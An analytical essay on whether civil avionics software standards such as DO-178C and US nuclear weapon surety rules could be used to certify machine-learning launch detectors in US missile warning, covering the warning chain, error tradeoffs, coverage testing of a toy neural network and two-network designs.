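# Could avionics and nuclear safety standards certify AI for missile warning?

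## Missile warning, learned detectors and what certification means

Missile warning systems tell national leaders whether a missile attack is under way. The US system, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), is a network of satellites, radars, computers and staffed command centres. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. A president warned of an attack may have only minutes to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, so both kinds of error are grave: a false alarm, which reports a launch that did not happen, and a missed detection, which fails to report one that did. The United States had false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet Union had one in 1983.

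The US military is now looking at machine learning for the detection step. A learned detector is software that determines whether sensor data show a missile launch, using parameters fitted to example data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and reactors already work under standards for software whose failure could kill people. Whether those standards could certify a learned detector depends on where it would be used in the warning chain and on the kind of evidence each standard requires.

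### One launch through the chain

The most detailed public account of US procedure is SI 534-16, an instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear operations. Strategic Command released the 111-page text with redactions in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. The institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that a later instruction may have replaced it. Some of it is certainly out of date. The space missions that Strategic Command had then now belong to Space Command, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The instruction also covers data from the Defense Support Program satellites, the last two of which retired in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. But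 the basic arrangement was still in place in December 2022, when a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive had the service's warning units working as part of ITW/AA.

If a country fires an intercontinental missile at North America, infrared sensors on satellites pick up its very hot exhaust while the motor burns. The main sensors in the instruction belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Their data pass through relay stations to a control station at Buckley, Colorado, where crews and software combine them into an event report. Strategic Command describes this first step, detection, as identifying a launch or a nuclear explosion against a background of noise. The noise includes aurora, solar glare and interference, and a satellite can also look like a missile.

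In the next step, discrimination, analysts and software work out where the object came from and which way it is heading, to separate launches that threaten US interests from those that don't. The results are then sent to command centres by data link or voice, a step called notification.

Radar can confirm the report once the missile has climbed into view. The instruction covers warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among others, which detect the missile body by its echo instead of its heat. Confirming a launch with two sensor types that work on different physics is called dual phenomenology, and it is the main safeguard in the chain. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a rocket plume in the infrared, but it will not return a radar echo moving along a missile's path. Two infrared satellites viewing one plume from different angles ("stereo" coverage) locate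 a missile better than one does, but they don't give the same protection because both measure heat.

Dual phenomenology also has gaps. Strategic Command rated each sensor system Green if it covered at least 75 percent of the threat area, so up to a quarter of the area could lie outside radar coverage while the status board showed Green.

The last step is assessment. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, staff correlate the reports and make a recommendation. NORAD's commander then judges whether the event threatens North America and warns both governments. If the responsible command cannot make the assessment, Strategic Command does.

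Strategic Command's staff wrote that each step in this chain has an adjustable rate of anomalous reports, "but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". How far to adjust it depends on who receives the warning. For strategic warning, which goes to the president, they wrote that "there is little room for error". Theatre warning alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles with short flight times, and there commanders chose speed, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Hayes points out that both kinds of warning depend on the same satellites and control station. The U.S. Space Force also assigns the forces for both to a single unit, Delta 4, which cues missile defences as well. A detector set to suit theatre commanders could therefore be quite wrong for the president, even though the data come from the same source.

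Under the theatre rules, much of the control over errors was procedural. In peacetime an operator had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. A site commander could drop the second action in a crisis or war.

A certifier could not test software against the strategic requirement as it is worded. Strategic Command asked for information that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, but the passages Hayes quotes give no permitted rate of false or missed reports. Hayes thinks the insistence on "unambiguous" information is probably misleading, "if not delusional", because real sensor data are usually degraded. Before testing, someone would have to set permitted error rates, and those would have to be consistent with the admission that anomalous reports never go away.

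### What a learned detector would change

A programmer can write a detection rule by hand, such as one that opens a track if a source stays above a set brightness for five successive scans and moves as a missile under power could. An inspector can follow that rule from the requirement to the code and then to the tests, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. This recorded link is called traceability, and much of conventional software assurance depends on it.

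A learned detector works differently. It computes a score s(x; θ) from sensor data x, where θ stands for the parameters, which may number in the millions. During training, an algorithm searches for the θ that gives the smallest average error over past tracks that people have labelled real or false. In use, the software reports a launch when the score reaches a threshold τ. Two rates then describe its mistakes:

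- false-alarm rate = P(s ≥ τ, given that there was no launch)
- missed-detection rate = P(s < τ, given that there was a launch)

Raising τ lowers the first rate and raises the second. Strategic Command described this same adjustable tradeoff, and handwritten detectors have it too. But a learned detector computes its score from parameters that no one can match individually to requirements. The nearest thing to a written rule is the choice of training examples, and a launch unlike any of them may get a score that nobody intended.

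The clearest public example of such software is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a filter that the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. A track is a moving source that the processing software has picked out of the satellite data, well before anyone reports a launch. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch, so an 80 percent reduction would leave 240. Northrop Grumman's own page, *Ground Systems*, gives the reduction as 70 percent, which would leave 360, and describes the filter as a concept that draws on archives of real and false SBIRS tracks.

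Both percentages concern false tracks. Marking a real missile as false is the more dangerous error for such a filter, and Northrop Grumman's page has no figure for it. John Stengel, the company director who described the project to C4ISRNET in January 2024, said the aim was to sort no real missile wrongly. He also said the software would show doubtful tracks to an operator, who would decide. How much this helps depends on how carefully the operator looks at a track labeled "probably false" after seeing hundreds of others that really were false.

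Stengel said that when a country fields a new missile, the company adds it to the training scenarios. Retraining can shift any of the parameters, so the detector's behaviour may change on old missiles as well as new ones. Strategic Command's instruction put the warning system under strict configuration control, with boards to review changes. A board can read a ten-line change to a handwritten rule, but it can't read a new set of parameters in the same way and would need other evidence that nothing important got worse.

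### What is in service and what is not

As of late 2026, there is no public confirmation that US strategic warning uses a learned detector. Northrop Grumman planned to deliver its filter in early 2025, but *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview from November 2026, still described it as something that could help operators "if successful". The overview describes the present systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the incoming data. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official account, similarly describes crews on the Buckley operations floor watching tracks appear and making the decisions.

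Even so, the software around those crews is changing. A squadron at Buckley accepted new mission data processing in September 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery #2*. This missile warning upgrade has been fielded, but that alone doesn't show that it uses machine learning. New low-orbit satellites for detecting and tracking missiles were still in development in January 2026, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office. The new satellites' data will differ from the archives that an SBIRS filter learned from.

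In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, also asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software should combine satellite imagery, radar, video and intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who handles each one, to a person who supervises and can step in, or into a fully automated workflow. Contractors should show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. A detector could easily meet that purchasing requirement and still fail far too often for strategic warning.

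Peck presents the project as missile defence, which is a separate task from nuclear warning. Missile defence crews decide which interceptor to fire at which object, and a false alarm may waste an interceptor. Nuclear warning informs a decision about firing nuclear weapons at another country. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* is also about defence, and reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. These plans are not evidence that anyone has handed nuclear warning to AI. However, the two tasks are not fully separate, because some of the same radars serve both, and software bought for defence could later be used for warning.

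Other uses of machine learning exist only as proposals. Agahi discusses comparing a suspected launch with a library of known infrared signatures, and searching sensor readings for signs of a broken instrument. The second might catch a false alarm caused by faulty equipment.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. If the requirement is to flag any source above a certain brightness within ten seconds, an engineer can replay recorded data and time the response. Validation checks that the requirements suit the real need. Suppose engineers chose the brightness threshold with large, hot, slow-burning missiles in mind, and an adversary builds one with a short, cool burn. The software could pass every verification test and still miss that missile.

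Assurance is justified confidence, based on recorded evidence, that a system does what is required. For a warning processor, that evidence would include test logs, design reviews and fault reports that someone outside the project could examine. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets stated requirements. For example, according to the 2011 instruction, an office of Strategic Command certified SBIRS data for use in ITW/AA.

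Failures also come in two types that need different remedies. A random failure is a hardware breakdown at an unpredictable time, such as a receiver burning out at a relay station. A spare receiver is a good remedy, because the two are unlikely to burn out in the same hour. A systematic failure results from a fault in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, a detector trained on too few examples of solar glare may report a launch whenever the sun is at a certain angle, and a spare copy at the backup site would make the same mistake at the same time.

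Engineers call that a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent channels at once. Dual phenomenology guards against it only while the infrared and radar judgements stay separate. The Defense Innovation Unit wants an engine that would fuse satellite and radar data in one piece of software. If a warning system adopted that design and dropped the separate judgements, a single training fault could defeat both channels, even though the sensors still relied on different physics.

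Four families of standards are relevant to these problems. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to meet objectives for requirements, code and tests. The number of objectives grows with the software's design assurance level (DAL), from E up to A. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets a target for how often it may fail dangerously. Nuclear power regulators license the digital systems that shut down a reactor and pay particular attention to whether one software fault could disable several channels. The US Defense Department's nuclear surety rules are meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

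These families require different kinds of evidence, and one kind can't replace another. If an auditor finds that a developer followed every written rule for reviewing training data, that supports a claim about how the developer worked but doesn't establish how often the detector errs. A tester who replays 10,000 archived false tracks and gets 20 launch reports can estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent for tracks like those in the archive. A mathematician might prove that changing the brightness of a recorded plume by up to 2 percent never changes the detector's answer. The proof covers every such change, including ones that no tester tried, but it doesn't cover a change of 3 percent or a different missile.

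An operating record is evidence of how the detector performed under the conditions it met. Ten years without a false alarm would be considerable evidence that false alarms are rare under those conditions. Evidence about missed detections would come from tests, space launches and regional wars, because no country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack.

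## What the avionics software standard demands of code

Civil aviation has had a written software standard since 1982, when the US organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the first version. That long history makes it a good place to see what compliance can show about a learned detector. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts compliance with the current version, DO-178C, as one way, though not the only way, to get aircraft software approved.

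The safety record of aircraft software is very good. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) knew of no crash in passenger service attributed to a software error, although he thinks the experience and caution of aircraft companies may deserve part of the credit. He wrote before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, caution that despite such records, little is known about whether software safety standards work.

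### How the harm from a failure sets the level

Engineers first work out, in a separate safety assessment, what could happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst effect sets the software's DAL, which determines how many objectives the software must meet.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
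| B | Hazardous: a large cut in safety margins, or a crew too burdened to work reliably | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The objective counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Some sources give different counts, probably because they describe the previous version, DO-178B, for which Rushby gives 66, 65, 57 and 28. The objectives cover planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certifying authority. At higher levels, people outside the development team must carry out more of the checks.

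The step from D to C is by far the largest, adding 36 objectives. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA, reconstructed the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. According to the study, level C is the first at which developers must produce and check low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. The need for low-level requirements matters a great deal for neural networks.

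Each level also corresponds to a tolerable failure rate. For a catastrophic failure it is about one in a billion per flight hour, and Rushby shows where such a number could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. With 10 systems per aircraft and 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per system, each condition must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. DO-178C's objectives concern whether the software is correct, so developers can comply without measuring a failure rate.

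A missile warning centre is on the ground, so DO-278A, the counterpart for ground-based air traffic software, is the closer match. Holloway and Graydon describe it as very similar to DO-178C but under a different regulatory scheme. The top grade in DO-278A is Assurance Level 1, for software that could have a catastrophic effect on an aircraft, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). Both standards' scales measure harm to aircraft and the people in them, and neither covers a false warning that contributes to a nuclear war. A warning authority would therefore have to write its own severity scale before it could assign a level. It would also have to decide how much credit to give for human review.

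### From requirement to test

The earlier handwritten rule that opens a track after five successive bright scans is a high-level requirement. It should trace up to a system requirement, such as reporting launches within a certain time. A low-level requirement might be to add one to a counter at each bright scan, reset the counter at a dim one, and open a track when it reaches five. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code. Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. They check that five successive bright scans open a track and that four bright scans followed by a dim one do not.

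The links between requirements, code and tests have to work in both directions. A requirement with no test means someone forgot to write one, and a line of code with no requirement may make the software do something nobody asked for.

All of this concerns correctness. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* explains how correctness can still support a claim about safety. DO-178C assumes that the system requirements already include everything needed for safety. If they do, software that meets them is safe enough. The requirements are therefore the weak point, and Rushby found that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

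It may not be possible to write adequate requirements for a learned detector. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement an "actionable specification" if engineers can refine it into a precise statement of what the system should do with a given input. His example is software that classifies pictures of birds. The developers may have many gigabytes of pictures, but it isn't clear what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Similarly, engineers can require a detector to find missile plumes seen through cloud at an awkward sun angle, but if they could specify exactly what such a plume looks like in the data, they could write the detection rule by hand instead of training a model.

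### What coverage measures

Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage, required at levels A to C, means the tests run every statement at least once. Decision coverage, required at levels A and B, means every decision in the code also comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required at level A, adds that the tests must show each condition within a decision affecting the outcome by itself.

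Suppose the code reports a source if it is bright AND moving. Two tests are enough for decision coverage: a bright, moving source (report) and a dim, still one (no report). But if the programmer typed OR by mistake, both tests would still pass. MC/DC needs three tests:

| Bright | Moving | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Report |
| Yes | No | No report |
| No | Yes | No report |

Only the movement changes between the first and second rows, and the result changes with it. The first and third rows show the same for brightness. If the code mistakenly used OR, the second test would produce a report and expose the mistake. MC/DC also needs fairly few tests, in the ideal case only one more than the number of conditions. The tool company LDRA gives an example with six conditions, where 7 tests are enough and trying every combination would take 64.

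### The same measure on a small network

Now replace the handwritten rule with a very small neural network. It takes a brightness b and a movement score m, and computes two intermediate values and a final score:

- h₁ = max(0, b + m − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, b − 3)
- s = h₁ − 2h₂

The software reports a launch if s is at least 1. The numbers that multiply and shift the inputs are the network's parameters, or weights, which training would normally set. The code is short. It loops over the two intermediate values, replaces any negative result with zero, adds up the score and compares it with the threshold.

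| Test | b | m | h₁ | h₂ | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No report |
| 2. Launch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Report |
| 3. Brighter launch | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Report |

The first two tests already run every line and take every branch both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so they achieve MC/DC as well. The third test makes h₂ positive, so every unit in the network has been active at least once, which meets a coverage measure that researchers have proposed specifically for neural networks. The network gives the right answer in all three tests.

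Then a missile arrives with b = 6 and m = 1. Now h₁ is 6, h₂ is 3 and s is 0, so the software reports nothing. With m at 1, this network misses every launch brighter than 5. Changing a single weight from −2 to −0.5 would fix this by raising s to 4.5, and the code, the coverage and the three test outcomes would stay the same.

A programmer who wanted the code to ignore very bright sources would have had to write a branch, such as "if brightness is above 5, do not report". The three tests would never have taken that branch, so the coverage tool would have flagged it and someone would have asked why it was there. The network's arithmetic produces the same behaviour without a separate branch, so the tool can't detect it.

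Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100 percent code coverage (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2021). Goodloe also considers coverage of a network's units easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

### Coverage as a check on the tests

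One reply is that this objection overstates what coverage is meant to do. Under DO-178C, structural coverage analysis checks whether the tests written from the requirements were thorough enough, and exposes code with no requirement behind it. Holloway points out that the standard does not treat this analysis as a form of testing, still less as a proof of safety.

The reply is right that an assessor should not reject a learned detector just because full coverage fails to prove it safe, since full coverage never proved handwritten code safe either. But coverage of the small network also failed as a check on the tests, because it did not show that they needed to include a brighter missile. Finding such gaps would require another method.

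Holloway notes that DO-178C lets developers replace the activities it describes if the certifying authority agrees. It is hard to show that a substitute serves the same purpose, however, because the standard seldom gives the reason for an objective. Rushby finds three plausible purposes for the MC/DC test-coverage objective alone: ensuring thorough tests, ensuring very detailed requirements and finding unreachable code. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists exhaustive input testing as an alternative method, but this is impractical for images. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁹¹⁵² possible images to test.

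There is a deeper problem with how evidence of correctness supports a low failure rate in the first place. Rushby offers an explanation based on the chance that software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

Aircraft certifiers in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely on good development to make the first very small. This can work for a few thousand lines of careful code, but not for a detector that is known to make mistakes. If those mistakes count as safety failures, the first factor is 1, and following the rules more carefully doesn't reduce it. The result then depends only on the second factor, which testers have to measure.

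### Where the links break

In the small network, an inspector might guess that the weight of −2 came from training examples of very bright solar glare. In a network with millions of weights, each weight affects many answers and each training example can shift many weights, so no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Engineers can still trace the inference code to the arithmetic it performs, and the training images to written requirements. But they can't trace the weights to the images, because the training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce an average error without recording why each one has its value.

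DO-178C has a category, called parameter data items, for files such as configuration tables that change what software does without changing its code. Weights seem to fit this category, but developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Although some algebra is enough to do this for the small network, Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large one and don't use the category.

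Making a neural network deterministic would not make it easier to trace. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that traceability under DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour, and that a network may give different outputs for identical inputs because it samples them at random. Many text generators do this, but a detector with frozen weights does not need to sample, and engineers can make its execution repeatable.

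Several of DO-178C's objectives presuppose determinism and a design that a person can understand, though none explicitly requires either. A test with an expected result is of little use if the result varies between runs, and reviewers can't judge whether a design is accurate and consistent if they can't follow it. The standard does explicitly require traceability, which at level C and stricter levels extends to the low-level requirements.

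SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint group on machine learning in 2019. They published its gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), as AIR6988 in the SAE series and ER-022 in EUROCAE's. It compares existing software, hardware and system standards with typical machine learning development, for both aircraft and ground systems, and sets out what a new standard would need. Dmitriev and colleagues note that it doesn't go into individual objectives, and they did that themselves without waiting for the new machine learning guidance.

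### Learned systems under the existing rules

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned component can meet every applicable level D objective, assuming the work is divided as follows. Engineers write the requirements in ordinary text, train the network as part of system design, and freeze its weights. They then give the network to the programmers in place of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights, and testers can check the finished software against the text. This is a sound reading of the rules, but the argument works because level D omits the difficult demands. Dmitriev and colleagues left higher levels to later work.

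The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, then built a prototype, described in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They trained a network to find airport signs in camera images from a taxiing aircraft and considered three uses for it. Reading signs aloud to a pilot would be level D, braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign would be level C, and steering an autonomous aircraft would be level B or A. The network is the same in all three. Similarly, an unchanged missile detector could move to a higher level if a warning centre began to rely on it more.

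The researchers used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30 percent of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. They arbitrarily set the pass mark at 95 percent of signs found, and the network found more than 99 percent. They had kept adding training images and retesting until it passed, so the score probably somewhat overstates the network's performance. A test on roughly 200 images also can't reveal failures that happen once in 100,000. Testing and peer review were still enough to meet the level D objectives the researchers examined. For levels A to C, they could only list possible remedies.

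The next design, described by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) in *Runway Sign Classifier*, used one of those remedies. It aimed at level C by adding a second network with a different structure. Different people built this network in a different programming language and trained it on images from a different simulator. A simple monitor compares the two networks' answers and blocks the output if they disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

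They also made the data easier to trace by tagging each image with the requirements it served. A reviewer could see, for example, that 228 images showed fair weather and only 48 showed snow. The tags are useful evidence about the training data, but they don't link the requirements to the model's weights.

Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the final code, and justified the other 5 by pointing to the two-network design. Those 5 include the objectives where traceability and coverage break down, so the design compensates for evidence that is still missing. They left the autonomous version, at level B or A, for future work.

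The design would also transfer badly to missile warning, because it gives no answer when its two networks disagree. Dmitriev and colleagues set the monitor to keep the system available at least 95 percent of the time. A pilot can look out of the window when the system doesn't identify a sign, but a warning system that gives no answer about a launch has missed it. Suppose each network misses 1 percent of launches and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless sources, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01 percent but raises missed launches to 1.99 percent. If both teams trained on the same archive of satellite tracks, their errors would probably overlap, and false alarms would fall by less. A warning centre could send disagreements to an operator instead of blocking them, but the safety case would then depend on how well that person judged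 them.

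## What the nuclear weapon safety rules cover and demand

DO-178C grades software by the harm it could do to an aircraft. A warning authority that wanted rules written with nuclear war in mind might turn to the nuclear surety rules, which govern the weapons themselves. The Department of the Air Force sets out its rules for software in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual known as DAFMAN 91-119.

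The Air Force last amended the manual in August 2022 and is now replacing it. More than 80 weapons safety experts met for three days to rewrite it. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition later that year, but the 2022 text was still current in July 2026, and no newer edition seems to have come out since. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* lists keeping up with emerging technology as one aim of the rewrite, but neither that article nor the 2022 text mentions machine learning.

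### The four surety standards

The manual applies four standards that the Defense Department sets for every US nuclear weapon system. Their current wording is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). In short, the armed services must take measures to prevent:

1. a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion
2. anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or when competent authority directs it
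3. any of those steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

Pre-arming sets a weapon up so that the later steps will start the detonation sequence. "Prevent" means making an event as unlikely as possible, without a guarantee that it will never happen. The standards contain no numbers, and *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996) already described them as qualitative.

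The reference to digital means is new. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the four standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and officials updated them because nuclear weapons increasingly rely on digital technology. Older service manuals stay in force until the services revise them, so DAFMAN 91-119 still uses the previous fourth standard, which requires only adequate security.

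### Critical Signals and human intent

The Department of the Air Force bases its software rules on Critical Signals, which are actions or messages that help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or to make it safe again. Examples are entering the code that unlocks a weapon, consenting to pre-arm it, igniting a missile's motors and confirming the target's location. Each signal that readies a weapon must begin with human intent, meaning an action by an authorised person.

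Suppose a bomber crew receives a valid order. Someone enters the unlocking code, and a crew member separately consents to pre-arm the bomb. The software may assemble the unique pre-arming signal only after both actions, and it must not store that signal beforehand in a usable form. The software must receive two distinct human actions that nobody could make by accident before the final irreversible step of release. It may automate that step only if people have already taken the earlier ones. One action is enough to stop the process, and the command to make the weapon safe takes priority over every other message.

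The manual also warns designers against systems that proceed unless someone stops them, such as one that automatically pre-arms a weapon unless the operator flips a switch.

### Why missile warning appears to fall outside

DAFMAN 91-119 covers nuclear weapon system software that handles data used to target, pre-arm, arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon, or to authorise or monitor its use. The words "authorise" and "monitor" might seem to include missile warning, since a warning helps a president decide whether to authorise a nuclear strike, and a satellite that watches for enemy launches arguably monitors the use of nuclear weapons.

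Neither reading fits the text well. The manual defines authorisation as entering a code or operating a similar mechanism that directly permits the use of a warhead, and its detailed rules on monitoring concern the state of the US weapon. The software must also belong to a nuclear weapon system, which the Department of Defense defines as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people, but this definition does not list warning sensors. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) applies to the Space Force, which runs the warning satellites, but it has almost the same definition, so its rules don't appear to cover the Space Force's warning software.

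Drawing the line here makes sound engineering sense. DAFMAN 91-118, a companion manual on weapon design (Department of the Air Force, 2023), allows a ground-launched missile to fire only when people intentionally operate its authorisation and launch controls. No other system may authorise a launch or start the sequence. The weapon system must not contain enough information to launch until an Emergency Action Message (the coded order) arrives. A detector that reports an imaginary attack therefore can't fire a missile unless people believe the report and act on it.

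Other rules may exist that are not public. The Defense Department leaves the safety of nuclear command and control to a classified directive, which may or may not cover warning software.

The nearest precedent in the public rules is an exemption from nuclear safety certification for the software that crews use to plan aircraft missions. Targeting data is a Critical Signal, but the software is exempt because the operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. The same reasoning would exempt a missile detector, since the president supplies the intent.

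This reasoning settles who is responsible, but it does not make the data accurate. If the planning software swapped two digits of a coordinate, an operator who typed in the result would still supply the human intent, but the weapon would be aimed at the wrong place. Someone could catch that error before take-off by comparing the coordinates with the order or a map. A president who is told that 200 missiles are on their way has only a few minutes and no independent way to confirm it, so the human step is a weaker check on a detector than on a flight plan.

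Software that only exchanges data with critical software faces a lighter requirement, Nuclear Safety Regression Testing. After an update, the developers can run these tests themselves to check that the change hasn't triggered an unauthorised Critical Signal or blocked a command to make a weapon safe. A detector that reported sunlight as 200 missiles could pass if its report didn't disturb the weapon's controls. Even this requirement probably doesn't apply to missile warning, because the publicly described warning chain ends with people in command centres and doesn't connect directly to launch software.

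### If a warning authority borrowed the rules

A warning authority could still choose to adopt the manual and treat a launch report as if it were a Critical Signal. The manual's rule on navigation data would transfer very well. A component that supplies this data normally needs independent verification, but the Department of the Air Force can waive this if the weapon combines two independent sources that rely on different phenomena, such as inertial navigation and radar. This is much the same idea as dual phenomenology. But the software that combines the two sources would most likely need the strictest review in the manual, because it affects whether the weapon has the right target. By analogy, separate infrared and radar processors could get a lighter review, while the Defense Innovation Unit's proposed engine, which would fuse both kinds of data, would get the strictest.

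The rules about the code itself are a worse fit. For a network with frozen weights, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data files count as software | Applies to the weights | They determine what the detector does |
| Source code is intelligible and easily audited | Fails | Reviewers can read the inference code but not the weights |
| Software cannot modify itself | Meets | The weights stay fixed in use |
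| Components that send Critical Signals have a single purpose | Unclear | The detector has one purpose, but its internal units may not |
| Developers have reviewed the source of outside code | Can meet | Harder if someone else trained the network |
| The fielded copy is identical to the certified one | Meets | A bit-for-bit comparison is enough |

The manual counts external parameters and data files as software if they affect what a weapon system does, so the detector's weights would have to meet the same rules as its code. A developer could not exempt the weights by arguing that they are just numbers and that the detector is only a few hundred lines of arithmetic, which anyone can review.

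Reviewers must evaluate software's source code, which should be intelligible even if another program generated it, but millions of weights are not intelligible. The developer could reply that weights are more like a compiled program, which nobody expects to read, and that the real source is the training data and the training program. The analogy is fair, and the manual has a procedure for compiled programs, in which an independent team rebuilds the program from its source and compares the result with the delivered copy, bit for bit.

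For a learned detector, the team would repeat the training and should get exactly the same weights. This is possible only if the developers controlled every source of randomness, including the order of the training examples and the rounding in parallel calculations. Even then, reviewers would learn less from an exact match than they do with ordinary code, where reading the source and confirming that the compiled program matches it shows them a great deal about how the program behaves. After reading the training data and repeating the training, they would still have to find out what the network learned.

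A frozen network can easily comply with the ban on self-modification, and developers can enforce the ban by storing the weights in read-only memory. A detector that kept learning from each day's satellite data would probably violate it.

Checking that the fielded copy matches the certified one is also easy, but the rule would slow updates. Retraining the detector on a new missile, or moving an old version to a different type of processor, would create a new configuration that needs certification before anyone could use it. For any nuclear critical software, the manual bars continuous delivery, in which developers send out frequent updates after mostly automated tests. It also forbids critical software to accept messages from other software that developers update this way. These restrictions protect against a bad update, but they could leave a detector untrained on a missile that is already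 in service.

The single-purpose rule applies to the lowest-level components that directly start or pass on a Critical Signal. A neural network detector that only scores tracks has one purpose as a whole, but a single unit inside it may respond to plumes, glare and satellites. A developer could satisfy the wording by adding a small handwritten routine that only sends the report once the score reaches the threshold, but the network's score would still determine whether the report is sent.

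Developers may use open-source or commercial software only if they have the source code and have fully reviewed it. Common software for running neural networks is large, so it may be quicker to rewrite the arithmetic in C, one of the three languages the manual permits. Starting from a network that another company had trained would be harder to justify, because reviewers can't understand its weights by reading them. The training software might not need certification, because an assessor could put it in the same category as compilers and test tools, for which the manual doesn't require it. These tools should still be mature, suit the task and come from a reputable supplier. Developers must also obtain compilers in a way that keeps anyone from planting malicious code, for example by buying them without revealing what they are for, and the Air Force can rule out a tool or vendor that it considers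 a threat. Applying these precautions to training software would make sabotage harder, but nobody would have to certify the program with the most influence over the detector's behaviour.

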